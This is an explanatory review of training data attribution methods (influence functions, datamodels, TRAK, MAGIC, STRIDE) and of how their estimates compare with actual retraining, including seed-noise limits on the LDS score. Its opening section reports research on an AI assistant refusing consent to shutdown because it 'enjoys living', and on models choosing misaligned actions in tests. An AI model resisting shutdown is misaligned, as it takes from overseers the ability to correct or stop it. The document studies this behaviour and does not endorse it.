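# Gradient-based estimates of how models change when training data is removed, compared with actual retraining

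## Predicting how a model would behave if its training data were changed

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning research that connects a trained model's behavior to the examples it learned from. Its central question is how the model would behave if its developers had trained it on different data, usually the same data minus some of the examples. The direct way to find out is to remove those examples and train again. Retraining a large model more than a few times is too expensive, so researchers have built methods that estimate the answer from models they already have. The natural test of such a method is how closely its estimates match the results of actual retraining.

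*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines an exchange in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant declines, saying that it enjoys living and learning. Grosse and colleagues searched part of the training text of a 52-billion-parameter language model and scored each passage by its estimated effect on that reply. The highest-scoring passage was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. Another high-scoring passage was about a man close to death in a desert.

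The ranking does not establish that the reply comes from stories like these, because it does not show whether a model trained without them would also decline. Nobody trained such a model, including Grosse and colleagues, who warn that their method has been poor at predicting the effect of this kind of retraining in neural networks.

Researchers occasionally measure the effect of removing data by actually retraining a model without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared two language models of 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI (about 9% of the main training data). On test questions that offer an aligned and a misaligned course of action, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered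 text chose it 31% of the time. The difference may not be due to deletion alone, because Tice and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the corpus the same size. The experiment also tested the removal of only one large group of documents, and each training run took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip. Testing whether a particular subset of those documents made the difference would require another run.

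### Training as a function of the data

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it (billions of them, in a language model). Training sets them. For each training example zᵢ, a loss L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on that example: how low a probability it gives to the word that actually came next, for instance. Training on a set S looks for the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible:

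θ*(S) = the θ that minimises Σ L(zᵢ, θ), summed over all zᵢ in S.

No formula gives this minimum for a neural network, so the training algorithm approaches it in steps. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient of their loss, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The two main sources of randomness are the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A random seed fixes both. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model, and the two models' predictions can differ on individual inputs.

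To talk about changing the data, it helps to make the data an input like any other. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do this with data weights. Each of the n training examples gets a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 keeps the example, a weight of 0 removes it, and anything in between makes it count in part. A whole training set is then just a list of weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), and the full set is a list of ones. A learning algorithm A turns the weights into trained parameters, and a measurement φ reads a single number off the resulting model. Chaining the two gives the model output function:

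f(w) = φ(A(w)).

A includes everything else about training, from the network's architecture to the step size, and is held fixed. The query is the test example or behaviour under study, and φ is the number that represents it. For a language model, φ might be the loss on one sentence. For an image classifier, it is often the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class.

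A toy case has all of these parts. Take the numbers 1, 2 and 6 as training data, let the model be a single parameter θ, and let the loss on each number be its squared distance from θ. The best fit is the weighted average, so if the output is simply θ itself,

f(w) = (1·w₁ + 2·w₂ + 6·w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

The model's output is 3 when every training example has weight 1, and 1.5 when the third example's weight, w₃, is 0. The difference, −1.5, is the third example's leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output changes when we remove that example and retrain the model on the rest.

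An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to one training example for one query, estimating how much that example changes the model output. The score is usually positive when the example's presence raises the output, so an accurate score and the leave-one-out effect have opposite signs. Papers differ on this convention, so it should be checked before comparing their results. Unlike the leave-one-out effect, which is a property of f, the score is an estimate and can be wrong.

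An estimate that doesn't match retraining may still be accurate for a different quantity. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on small pictures of clothing, a setting with a single best solution, where they could compute effects precisely instead of estimating them. Ranking the training pictures by their effect on the query's loss gave a clearly different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw score for a class. Removing a picture and increasing its weight also produced different orders. None of these differences came from estimation error. Two methods can therefore disagree and both be right if they measure different outputs or different changes to the data, so a fair comparison with retraining has to use the same output and the same change on both sides.

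### Why retraining for every question is out of reach

In the toy case, you can evaluate f at new weights by hand. For a neural network, the only exact way is to retrain the model. Koh and Liang brought the leave-one-out question into modern machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They called retraining for each removed example "prohibitively slow", and models have grown much larger since.

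Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example in a training set of n examples takes n retrainings in addition to the original run. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text. If each retraining took as many chip-hours as one of Tice and colleagues' runs, measuring every leave-one-out effect in C4 would take about 7.3 trillion chip-hours. Removing one of the 365 million passages also probably shifts the output much less than changing the seed does, so unless the experimenter holds the seed fixed, each removal must be repeated many times before its effect can be distinguished from random variation.

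Most practical questions concern groups of examples. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) imagines an artist whose work is in the training data of a model that later generates something resembling it. The question is whether the model would still have produced the piece without any of the artist's work. We can't answer this by removing one example at a time, because if the training set holds two copies of a picture, removing either one may change almost nothing while removing both changes a lot. The toy case behaves similarly: removing the 1 raises the output by 1, removing the 2 raises it by 0.5, and removing both raises it by 3.

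So a complete answer needs the value of f for every subset of the training data. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n examples, so three examples have eight. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each example with its average effect across all possible subsets of the others. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note that computing it exactly would also take 2ⁿ retrainings, which they call infeasible "for even tiny datasets".

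### Causing an output and supporting it

A search engine can find training text related to an output in moments, and with far less computation than gradient-based estimates. But it doesn't predict how the output would change if that text were removed from the training data.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, and a contributive one points to training data that led the model to produce it. In their running example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the model never trained on it. A training document contributes to the answer if the output depends on the model having seen that document, whatever its subject.

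Chang and colleagues compared how well two methods find passages that state a fact and passages that make a model more likely to predict it. For about 5,400 factual queries, they retrieved passages from C4 with BM25, a classic search formula that matches words, and with TrackStar, their own method, which compares gradients. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, scoring 0.687 to TrackStar's 0.338 on a measure where 1 means that such a passage always comes first. They then gave the trained 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the fact became. Averaged over the top ten passages, the gain was 0.83% for BM25 and 2.11% for TrackStar.

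That second test favors gradient methods, since a gradient score roughly predicts the effect of one extra training step, and adding a step at the end of training is different from removing data from the start. Still, some of the passages support the same conclusion. For the fact that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top-ranked passage was the biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, which contains nothing about the death. Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the model falls back on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. A passage that strengthens such an association can change the output without being evidence for the fact. They also found that the two kinds of attribution became more similar as models grew and trained for longer, but still differed.

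Resemblance is an unreliable guide to a training example's influence in images too. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of a 7 that made it less confident about a test image of a 7. Comparing pixels could not have revealed this, because in that setting pixel similarity counts every image with the same label as helpful. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applies a stricter test to image generators by retraining them without the top-ranked training images and measuring how much worse they do on the generated picture. Removing the images that an off-the-shelf visual search ranks as most similar won't necessarily make the model do much worse.

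Methods that need little compute mostly rank training examples differently from those that need more, which limits their usefulness. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve scoring methods on seven language models and five tasks, and found almost no correlation between the rankings from gradients and those from text embeddings (lists of numbers that encode a text's meaning). Even among gradient methods, correcting for the curvature of the loss reordered the documents almost completely. The study did no retraining, so it doesn't establish which rankings are right. A gradient score more plausibly measures causal influence than a word match does, but this needs to be checked against models that were actually retrained.

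### Two routes to an estimate

No one can compute f for every possible training set, so every practical method replaces it with an approximation that is quick to compute and, ideally, accurate for the training sets that matter.

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output from the list of training examples included. Researchers fit it by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data and recording the output each time. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Datamodels*, and trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 to fit one set of datamodels. This was possible because the networks were small and took 17 seconds each to train. Pretraining a language model repeatedly in this way is infeasible, and Chang and colleagues describe even one run as expensive. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats datamodels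 as an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but usually too computationally demanding to use.

The other approach uses gradients from one trained model or a handful. It relies on the weights being continuous. If f changes smoothly as a weight falls from 1 to 0, then its slope at 1, where a trained model already exists, can help estimate its value at 0 without retraining. In the toy case, the slope of f with respect to w₃ is 1 at full weight, so a straight line predicts that removing the 6 will lower the output by 1. The true drop is 1.5, so the prediction has the right direction but the wrong size, because f curves as the weight falls. Neural networks add a second source of error because their slope is hard to compute and most methods only approximate it. Influence functions are the classic version of this idea, and much of the later work tries to estimate the slope more accurately while keeping the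 computation manageable.

How closely the second route matches real retraining depends heavily on the method. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and compared predicted with actual losses for 50 queries. They report rank correlations, where 1 means that a method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 means no better than chance. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.98. SOURCE, which splits the run into a few segments and approximates each, reached 0.39. Two methods that use only a single saved model scored lower still: EK-FAC (the method behind the Hal ranking) reached 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Because MAGIC has to work through the training run itself, it can't be applied to the original training of a model whose developers released only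 the finished parameters.

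## Datamodels: fitting a predictor to many retrained models

Engineers often replace a slow physical simulation with a surrogate, a simpler function fitted to a sample of its results. A datamodel is a surrogate for training. Each datamodel covers a single query, and its only input is which training examples are in the subset, not what they contain.

### The procedure

Ilyas and colleagues fitted their CIFAR-10 datamodels in five steps:

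1. Draw a random subset of the 50,000 training images, always of the same size (half of them, for example).
2. Train a new network from scratch on that subset.
3. Run the network on every query image and record its margin for the correct class.
4. Repeat with fresh subsets, hundreds of thousands of times.
5. For each query, fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the images in the subset.

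The regression describes each subset by an inclusion vector x, a list of n entries with a 1 for every training example in the subset and a 0 for every example left out. The datamodel is

g(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

and the weights β are the ones that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (g(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|,

where m is the number of retrained networks, xⱼ is the inclusion vector of the jth subset and yⱼ is the margin of the network trained on it. The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for each weight in proportion to its size and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The weight βᵢ then serves as the attribution score of example i, and the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its weights.

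The same pool of networks is used for every query, so fitting 60,000 datamodels (one for each test and training image) requires little more retraining than fitting one. When the query is a training image, its datamodel is fit using only the networks that were not trained on that image.

The margin is a better output to fit than whether each network classifies the query correctly. On more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, either every network is correct or every network is wrong, which leaves no variation in correctness to fit, but the margin still varies. Least squares also tends to work best when the random variation is roughly normal, so Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on a single subset and examined the distributions of correctness, confidence in the correct class, loss and margin. Only the margin was close to normally distributed.

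The L1 penalty reflects a guess that a prediction depends on only some of the training images. It also prevents overfitting. Without it, a regression on 300,000 networks made worse predictions for new subsets than a regression on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty. Ilyas and colleagues set λ separately for each query, using 50,000 networks held back from the fit.

Subset size is a harder choice because it changes what the weights mean. Suppose the query is a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset keeps most of the training set, nearly all of them contain plenty of similar planes, so the margin barely changes and each plane image gets a weight near zero, even though removing all of them together could change the margin a lot. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, so the regression can detect its joint effect. They work less well for an unusual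 query that depends on two or three particular images, because the regression attributes part of those images' effect to many others.

The toy case of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, where the model's output is their average, shows the same dependence. Fitting a datamodel to the three possible pairs gives weights of −1, −0.5 and 1.5, with an intercept of 3. Fitting one to the three single numbers gives −2, −1 and 3, with the same intercept. (When all subsets are the same size, the intercept can offset a constant added to every weight, so both fits use the weights that sum to zero.) Each fit is perfect for subsets of its own size, but the first predicts 4.5 for a model trained on the 6 alone, when the true output is 6.

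Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels at several subset sizes. They used a second dataset, Functional Map of the World (FMoW), which has 21,404 satellite images for training, sorted by land use.

| Share of training set kept | Fraction removed | CIFAR-10 networks | FMoW networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1,500,000 | none |
| 20% | 80% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
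| 75% | 25% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

Estimating a weight means comparing networks that trained on an image with networks that didn't, so the smaller group limits the estimate's precision. With the counts in the table, the smaller group has about 150,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and 75,000 for FMoW at every subset size. A machine with eight A100 GPUs could train 40,000 CIFAR-10 networks in a day, each on half the training data.

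### How accurate the predictions are

On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. It was this high partly because each "actual" margin was the average over 100 networks trained on the same subset, which removes most of the variation due to the random seed. Pooling all 10,000 test images also helps explain the high correlation. Some images are much easier than others, so a predictor that ignored the subset and used only each image's average margin would also do well. However, when Ilyas and colleagues plotted three randomly chosen images separately, the linear relationship held within each of them.

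Predicting the effect of removing chosen images is a harder test, because the resulting training sets are very different from random halves. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images (at most 2.6% of the training set). They chose which images to remove in several ways, including by highest datamodel weight, lowest weight, and the rankings of other attribution methods. They then retrained 10 or 20 times on the remaining images and averaged the margins. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96, again pooled over queries. The same test on 100 FMoW images, with datamodels fitted to 75% subsets, gave 0.90.

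The predictions became less precise when up to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set was removed, though the correlation stayed high. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 images whose weights were zero, and the margins hardly changed.

They also used datamodels to find how few training images a correct prediction depends on. For each of the 300 test images, they removed the 10 training images with the highest weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on, retraining 20 networks each time. They then estimated how many removals would reduce the average margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe. Their introduction reports that half of CIFAR-10 test predictions flip after removing fewer than 200 chosen images, but their detailed results give 250 or fewer. Retraining confirmed the flip for 92% of the test images. A fifth of the test images needed fewer than 40 removals, whereas the best of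 the other selection methods needed more than 600 to flip that many. This is strong evidence that the weights identify images that matter, because they used the datamodel only to choose which images to remove and measured the outcome on retrained networks.

### Comparing averages instead of fitting a regression

Two years earlier, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used a simpler estimator in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They wanted to know whether networks memorise unusual training examples and whether doing so helps them on similar test examples. To find out, they needed to estimate how each training example affects the chance of classifying each test example correctly.

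Measuring this by leaving out one example at a time takes about 1/σ² retrainings per example for a standard error of σ. For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that comes to 5 million retrainings. Feldman and Zhang instead trained models on random 70% subsets and computed a difference in means:

influence of i = (share of models trained with i that get the query right) − (share of models trained without i that get it right).

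Every model contributes to the estimate for every training example, so about 1/σ² models are enough for all the examples. However, the estimator measures the average effect of adding example i to a random subset of the data, which may differ from the effect of removing it from the full set.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 for 4,000 models, so the method can detect only fairly large effects. They kept pairs of training and test images with an estimated influence of at least 0.15. They ran this selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time, and got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of each set also appeared in the other.

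Retraining supported Feldman and Zhang's selection of 1,015 pairs of training and test images in their main CIFAR-100 run. When they removed all the training images in those pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, averaged over 100 runs.

The difference in means is closely related to a datamodel. In random halves of the data, the presence of one image is almost independent of which others are present, so the effects of the others average out, and the difference in means is nearly what a regression on all the images together would give. Ilyas and colleagues proved that for 50% subsets, the weights of an ordinary regression with no penalty converge to the differences in means, up to a constant factor, as the number of models grows. With a limited number of models, the L1 regression can still be much more accurate.

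### Why it takes so many models

A CIFAR-10 datamodel has 50,000 weights to estimate, one for each training image. Most images have a small effect on the margin compared with the variation from the random seed and the other images in the subset.

Let s be the standard deviation of the margin across m retrained networks, half of which trained on a given image. The difference in means for that image then has a standard error of roughly 2s/√m. For 300,000 networks, this is about 0.004s, small enough to detect quite a small effect. But predicting the output for a new subset means adding up thousands of weights, along with their errors. For n training examples, the variance of the total error is about s²·n/m, so with as many networks as training examples, the prediction error varies as much as the margin itself. Simple averages therefore need several times as many retrainings as training examples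 to predict well. A few thousand models can reveal the strongest individual pairs, as they did for Feldman and Zhang, but estimates from so few would predict the output for a new subset poorly.

The L1 penalty reduces this problem by setting most of the weights to zero, which removes their errors from the sum. Ilyas and colleagues compared the estimators on CIFAR-10 by computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs for each query, then averaging the correlations over the test set. Each actual output came from a single network and was not averaged over seeds.

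| Estimator | Output recorded | Networks | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Correct or not | 25,000 | 0.028 |
| Difference in means | Correct or not | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| Difference in means | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 |
| L1 regression | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 |

Using four times as many networks nearly doubled the correlation. Recording the margin instead of a yes-or-no result quadrupled it, and the L1 regression then raised it by another half.

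The best score here, 0.320, is far below the 0.99 reported earlier. The regression in the table used a third as many networks, but the gap is probably due mainly to the scoring. This test does not pool queries or average over seeds. Even a perfect datamodel would score below 1 on it, because no function of the training data can predict the part of a margin that depends on the seed.

Training more networks keeps improving the fit well beyond the few thousand typically used for differences in means. Park and colleagues estimate that an accurate fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of networks.

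Making each retraining faster saves computation, but it can remove the effect being measured. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, which was 720 times faster. They had found 18,099 training images with a substantial memorisation score using the full method, but found only 38 this way.

### Fewer measurements, without retraining

Another way is to take fewer measurements. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses compressive sensing, a signal-processing method that recovers a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements if most of the numbers are zero. Laboratories do something similar when they test mixtures of blood samples to find the few that are infected. If only k of n training examples affect a query, about k·log(n/k) measurements can be enough, which is about 617 for 50 influential passages among 11.4 million. STRIDE uses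 1,000 subsets and places each passage in 10 of them.

The recovery step is the same kind of L1 regression that Ilyas and colleagues used. The guarantee assumes that effects add up exactly and the measurements have no noise, but the outputs of retrained networks are very noisy.

STRIDE gets its measurements without retraining. Dagli and colleagues keep one trained language model frozen and train a small add-on for each subset, called a steering operator, which uses the model's internal activations to shift its predictions. The training makes the steered model better at predicting the text in the subset while keeping its predictions on other text roughly the same. The measurement is the change in the query's loss when the operator is switched on. The paper's introduction describes these measurements as fitted to the responses of actual retraining, but its method section explains that no retrained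 models are needed.

STRIDE simulates some extra training on a subset, which is different from training without it. Dagli and colleagues also train the operators so that their effects add up across subsets. Additivity is therefore partly built into STRIDE's measurements, whereas in an ordinary datamodel it is an assumption that held-out retrainings can test. For these reasons, STRIDE is closer to the methods that work from a single trained model than to a datamodel.

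Dagli and colleagues use retraining to evaluate attribution methods on four language models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters. They report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the outputs of retrained models, using 500 queries and 256 subsets that each kept 30% of the data. STRIDE scored 0.158, 0.179, 0.160 and 0.167, from the smallest model to the largest. AirRep, which learns to represent texts so that similarity reflects influence, came second on the three smaller models with 0.141, 0.159 and 0.144, and was too slow to run on the largest. STRIDE took about 10 hours on one H100 chip for the largest model.

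These scores are the highest in the comparison, but they are low in absolute terms and vary a lot between queries (the standard deviation for the largest model was 0.13). In other settings, STRIDE beat AirRep on two of four fine-tuning datasets and lost on the other two, although one of those losses is based on only five subsets. On CIFAR-10, two gradient methods did better than STRIDE.

The results also do not establish that influence is as sparse as the method requires. STRIDE typically gave nonzero scores to only about 55 passages per query in the pretraining experiments. But Dagli and colleagues set the L1 penalty at 80% of the level that would make every score zero, so the list would probably have been short even if influence were not sparse.

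### A reference standard that is also an estimate

Most attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the scores of its members. For a given query and way of drawing random subsets, datamodel regression looks for the scores that give these additive predictions the smallest expected squared error. With unlimited retraining and no penalty, no other additive method could have a smaller expected squared error on subsets of that kind. Park and colleagues therefore present datamodels as the "optimal" approach under the LDS, although this is not exactly right, because the LDS measures rank correlation and the regression minimises squared error.

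Fitted datamodels only approximate this ideal. They have estimation error because the number of retrained networks is limited and the L1 penalty shrinks the weights. They also have error from using a linear function, which more retraining can't remove. A datamodel fitted to too few networks could score below a good gradient method, but this would not mean that the gradient method was better than the best linear fit.

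The ideal also depends on the size of the subsets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes each fitted coefficient as the training example's influence on the query. More precisely, the coefficient reflects the example's average effect across random subsets of one size, which can be quite different from the effect of removing the example from the full training set. The effect is also averaged over random seeds, so a datamodel predicts what a training procedure tends to produce, not what one particular model would have done if trained with the same seed but without some of its data.

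## Scoring agreement with retraining when training itself is random

A model's outputs depend on its random seed, so only part of the gap between an attribution method's prediction and a retrained model comes from the method. The rest comes from the seed, whose effect no score for a training example can predict. The method's measured agreement with retraining can also change a great deal depending on which data researchers remove, how many times they retrain, and how they compare the results with the predictions.

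### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent work uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined in the paper that introduced TRAK. To calculate it, let τᵢ be the attribution score of training example i for a query. The prediction for a model trained on a subset S is then

g(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over all i in S.

The tester draws M random subsets of equal size, retrains on each one and records the actual outputs f(S₁), …, f(S_M). The LDS for that query is

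LDS = ρ( [g(S₁), …, g(S_M)], [f(S₁), …, f(S_M)] ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces the numbers in each list with their ranks and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks.

The toy case of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, where the model's output is their average, shows how this works. At full weight, the slopes of the output with respect to the three weights are −2/3, −1/3 and 1. Using these slopes as attribution scores gives the following predictions for the three possible pairs:

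| Training set | Sum of scores | Retrained output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 6 | 1/3 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 2/3 | 4 |

Both columns put the pairs in the same order, so the LDS is 1.

Park and colleagues' protocol for real networks has five steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set.
2. Train five models on each subset, which makes 500 in total.
3. For each query, average the output over the five models that share a subset.
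4. Compute the rank correlation between the 100 averages and the 100 predictions.
5. Average these correlations over 2,000 queries.

Resampling the 100 subsets gives a 95% confidence interval. The same 500 models are used for every query and method, so comparing another method requires no further retraining. Computing the correlation separately for each query avoids inflating it by pooling easy and hard queries.

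For classifiers, the output is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that class. This is a smoother version of the margin that Ilyas and colleagues used. Park and colleagues chose it partly because a linear function of the training set approximates it well. If no linear function of the training set approximates an output well, no method that adds up scores can reach a high LDS.

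### What the score leaves out

The LDS doesn't measure the size of effects. Multiplying every attribution score by 1,000 leaves the ranks unchanged. In the toy case, the slopes predict an output of 2 for the model trained on 1 and 2, when the true output is 1.5, but they still get a perfect score. The errors in size can be much larger for neural networks. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same chart as the true losses. A method with a high LDS can predict which of two subsets will give the lower loss, but it may not predict whether a model trained without an artist's work would still imitate it, because that depends on the size of the effect.

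The score is also weak evidence of how well a method predicts the effects of deliberately chosen removals. Suppose a prediction depends on 200 particular training images. A random half of the data contains about 100 of them, give or take 7, so none of the 100 subsets in a typical test will come close to leaving out all 200. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the results of small fluctuations around an even split of those images. A method could also identify the ten most important images correctly and still get a low score, because errors in the scores of the other 49,990 CIFAR-10 images add up.

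Finally, the LDS evaluates only additive predictions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different functions of the training set can have identical attribution scores. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a picture. Each copy has a Shapley value of half the total effect whether the output requires at least one copy or both, but removing one copy eliminates the effect only if both are required. The LDS doesn't distinguish these cases, so the paper argues that it isn't enough for judging nonlinear datamodels, whose direct predictions can account for such joint effects.

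### Other ways to test a method

The older test, leave-one-out correlation, correlates attribution scores with leave-one-out effects measured by retraining. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers have often used very few queries. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) note in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that Koh and Liang reported results for a single test example.

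Seed noise is a serious problem for this test. If s is the standard deviation of the output across seeds, the difference in mean output between m models trained with an example and m models trained without it has a standard error of s√(2/m). Measuring an effect of s/20 with a standard error half that size would take 3,200 models in each group. With far fewer, the effects measured by retraining are mostly noise, and even a perfect method would show a correlation with them close to zero.

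Another approach is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest for a query and then retrain. The better method is the one whose removals change the output more, or flip the prediction with fewer examples. Ilyas and colleagues used this test to flip CIFAR-10 predictions. It comes closer than the LDS to showing what people usually want to know, which is what would happen without the data that seems to matter. But it checks only the top of the ranking, and the removed examples differ for each method and query, so the retrained models can't be shared across them. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) groups this test with leave-one-out correlation and the LDS as measures that don't depend on a particular application, and notes that they typically need hundreds or thousands of retrainings.

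Mislabel detection takes much less compute. The tester gives some training examples wrong labels, trains on the result, and scores each example for its effect on its own loss. A network usually has to memorise a wrong label to fit it, so mislabeled examples should have high scores. The test measures what share of the wrong labels a person would find by checking examples from the highest score down. This is useful for cleaning data, but it involves no retraining on changed data and doesn't test predictions about other queries. The results can also vary widely between models, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they mislabeled 10% of two small image datasets and repeated the test on 50 trained models.

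### The average target and the single-model target

With a random seed, the output f(w) of a model trained with data weights w is a random variable. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂(w) into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The cross term is zero because f(w) − E[f(w)] averages to zero over seeds. The first part is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the expected output exactly. The second part is the variance due to the seed, which is the same for every data attribution method, so no method can reduce it.

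Most attribution research aims to predict the average target, E[f(w)], which is the expected output of a newly trained model. Ilyas and Engstrom instead propose the single-model target, which is the output one particular model would have had if it had been trained on changed data. They fix the initialisation, the data order and every other source of randomness, so f(w) is a deterministic function of the weights and the seed variance is zero.

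The right target depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to leave a data source out of the next training run wants the average target, since nobody can know in advance how the next seed will affect the result. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a certain answer wants the single-model target.

A method that perfectly predicts the single-model target can also predict the average target, by averaging its predictions over many seeds. The single-model target is harder in the sense that knowing the average doesn't reveal the effect for each seed. For example, if removing a document raises the loss by 3 with one seed and lowers it by 1 with another, the average is an increase of 1, but other pairs of effects have the same average. Averaging is guaranteed to work only if the single-model predictions are perfect, because an imperfect method may make the same error for every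 seed, which averaging wouldn't remove.

Holding the seed fixed doesn't always make retraining predictable. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give two reasons. Deleting an example can move all the later ones into different batches, and training can be chaotic, so that a tiny change early on leads to a very different final model. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the first problem by setting the removed example's weight to zero, which leaves every other example in its place. This doesn't prevent chaotic training, and their method works only for training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the example weights.

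### How high a perfect method could score

Seed noise limits the LDS of any method that predicts the average target. Consider one query, and let

- D be the variance of the expected output across random subsets,
- R be the variance of the output across seeds for a given subset, and
- m be the number of models that the tester averages for each subset.

Averaging m independent models divides the seed variance by m, so the recorded outputs have variance D + R/m. A perfect method predicts the expected output for every subset, and its predictions have variance D. The remaining noise is unrelated to the predictions, so the covariance between predictions and recorded outputs is also D. The Pearson correlation is therefore

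D / (√D · √(D + R/m)) = √( D / (D + R/m) ).

With D = 1 and R = 4, a perfect method reaches a correlation of only 0.45 when the tester trains one model per subset, and 0.75 when the tester trains five. An imperfect method's measured correlation is its correlation with the expected output multiplied by this ceiling.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the ratio R/D by training thousands of models on random halves of three datasets. They trained small image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. They also fine-tuned two language models, BERT on a question-answering dataset called QNLI and GPT-2 on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-2, with 20 seeds for each of 400 subsets. Putting their median ratios into the formula gives these ceilings:

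| Dataset | R/D | One model per subset | Five models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

(These are ceilings for Pearson correlation. If the outputs are roughly normal, the ceilings for rank correlation are lower by at most about 0.02.)

The seed probably matters less for the language models because they all start from the same pretrained parameters. Given the ceiling for CIFAR-10, the datamodel score of 0.320 in Ilyas and colleagues' single-network test is better than it first appears. If their networks were about as noisy as these, a perfect method would have scored about 0.48, and the datamodels' correlation with the expected output would have been roughly 0.67.

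The ceiling also depends on the fraction removed. If the effects of training examples are additive, D is proportional to the share of the data kept times the share removed, so it is about 25 times smaller for a 1% removal than for a 50% removal. With the same seed noise, the CIFAR-10 ceiling would fall to about 0.11 with one model per subset and 0.23 with five. Testing the average target on small removals therefore requires a great many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom could test 1% removals with one retraining per subset because they fixed the seed, which makes R zero.

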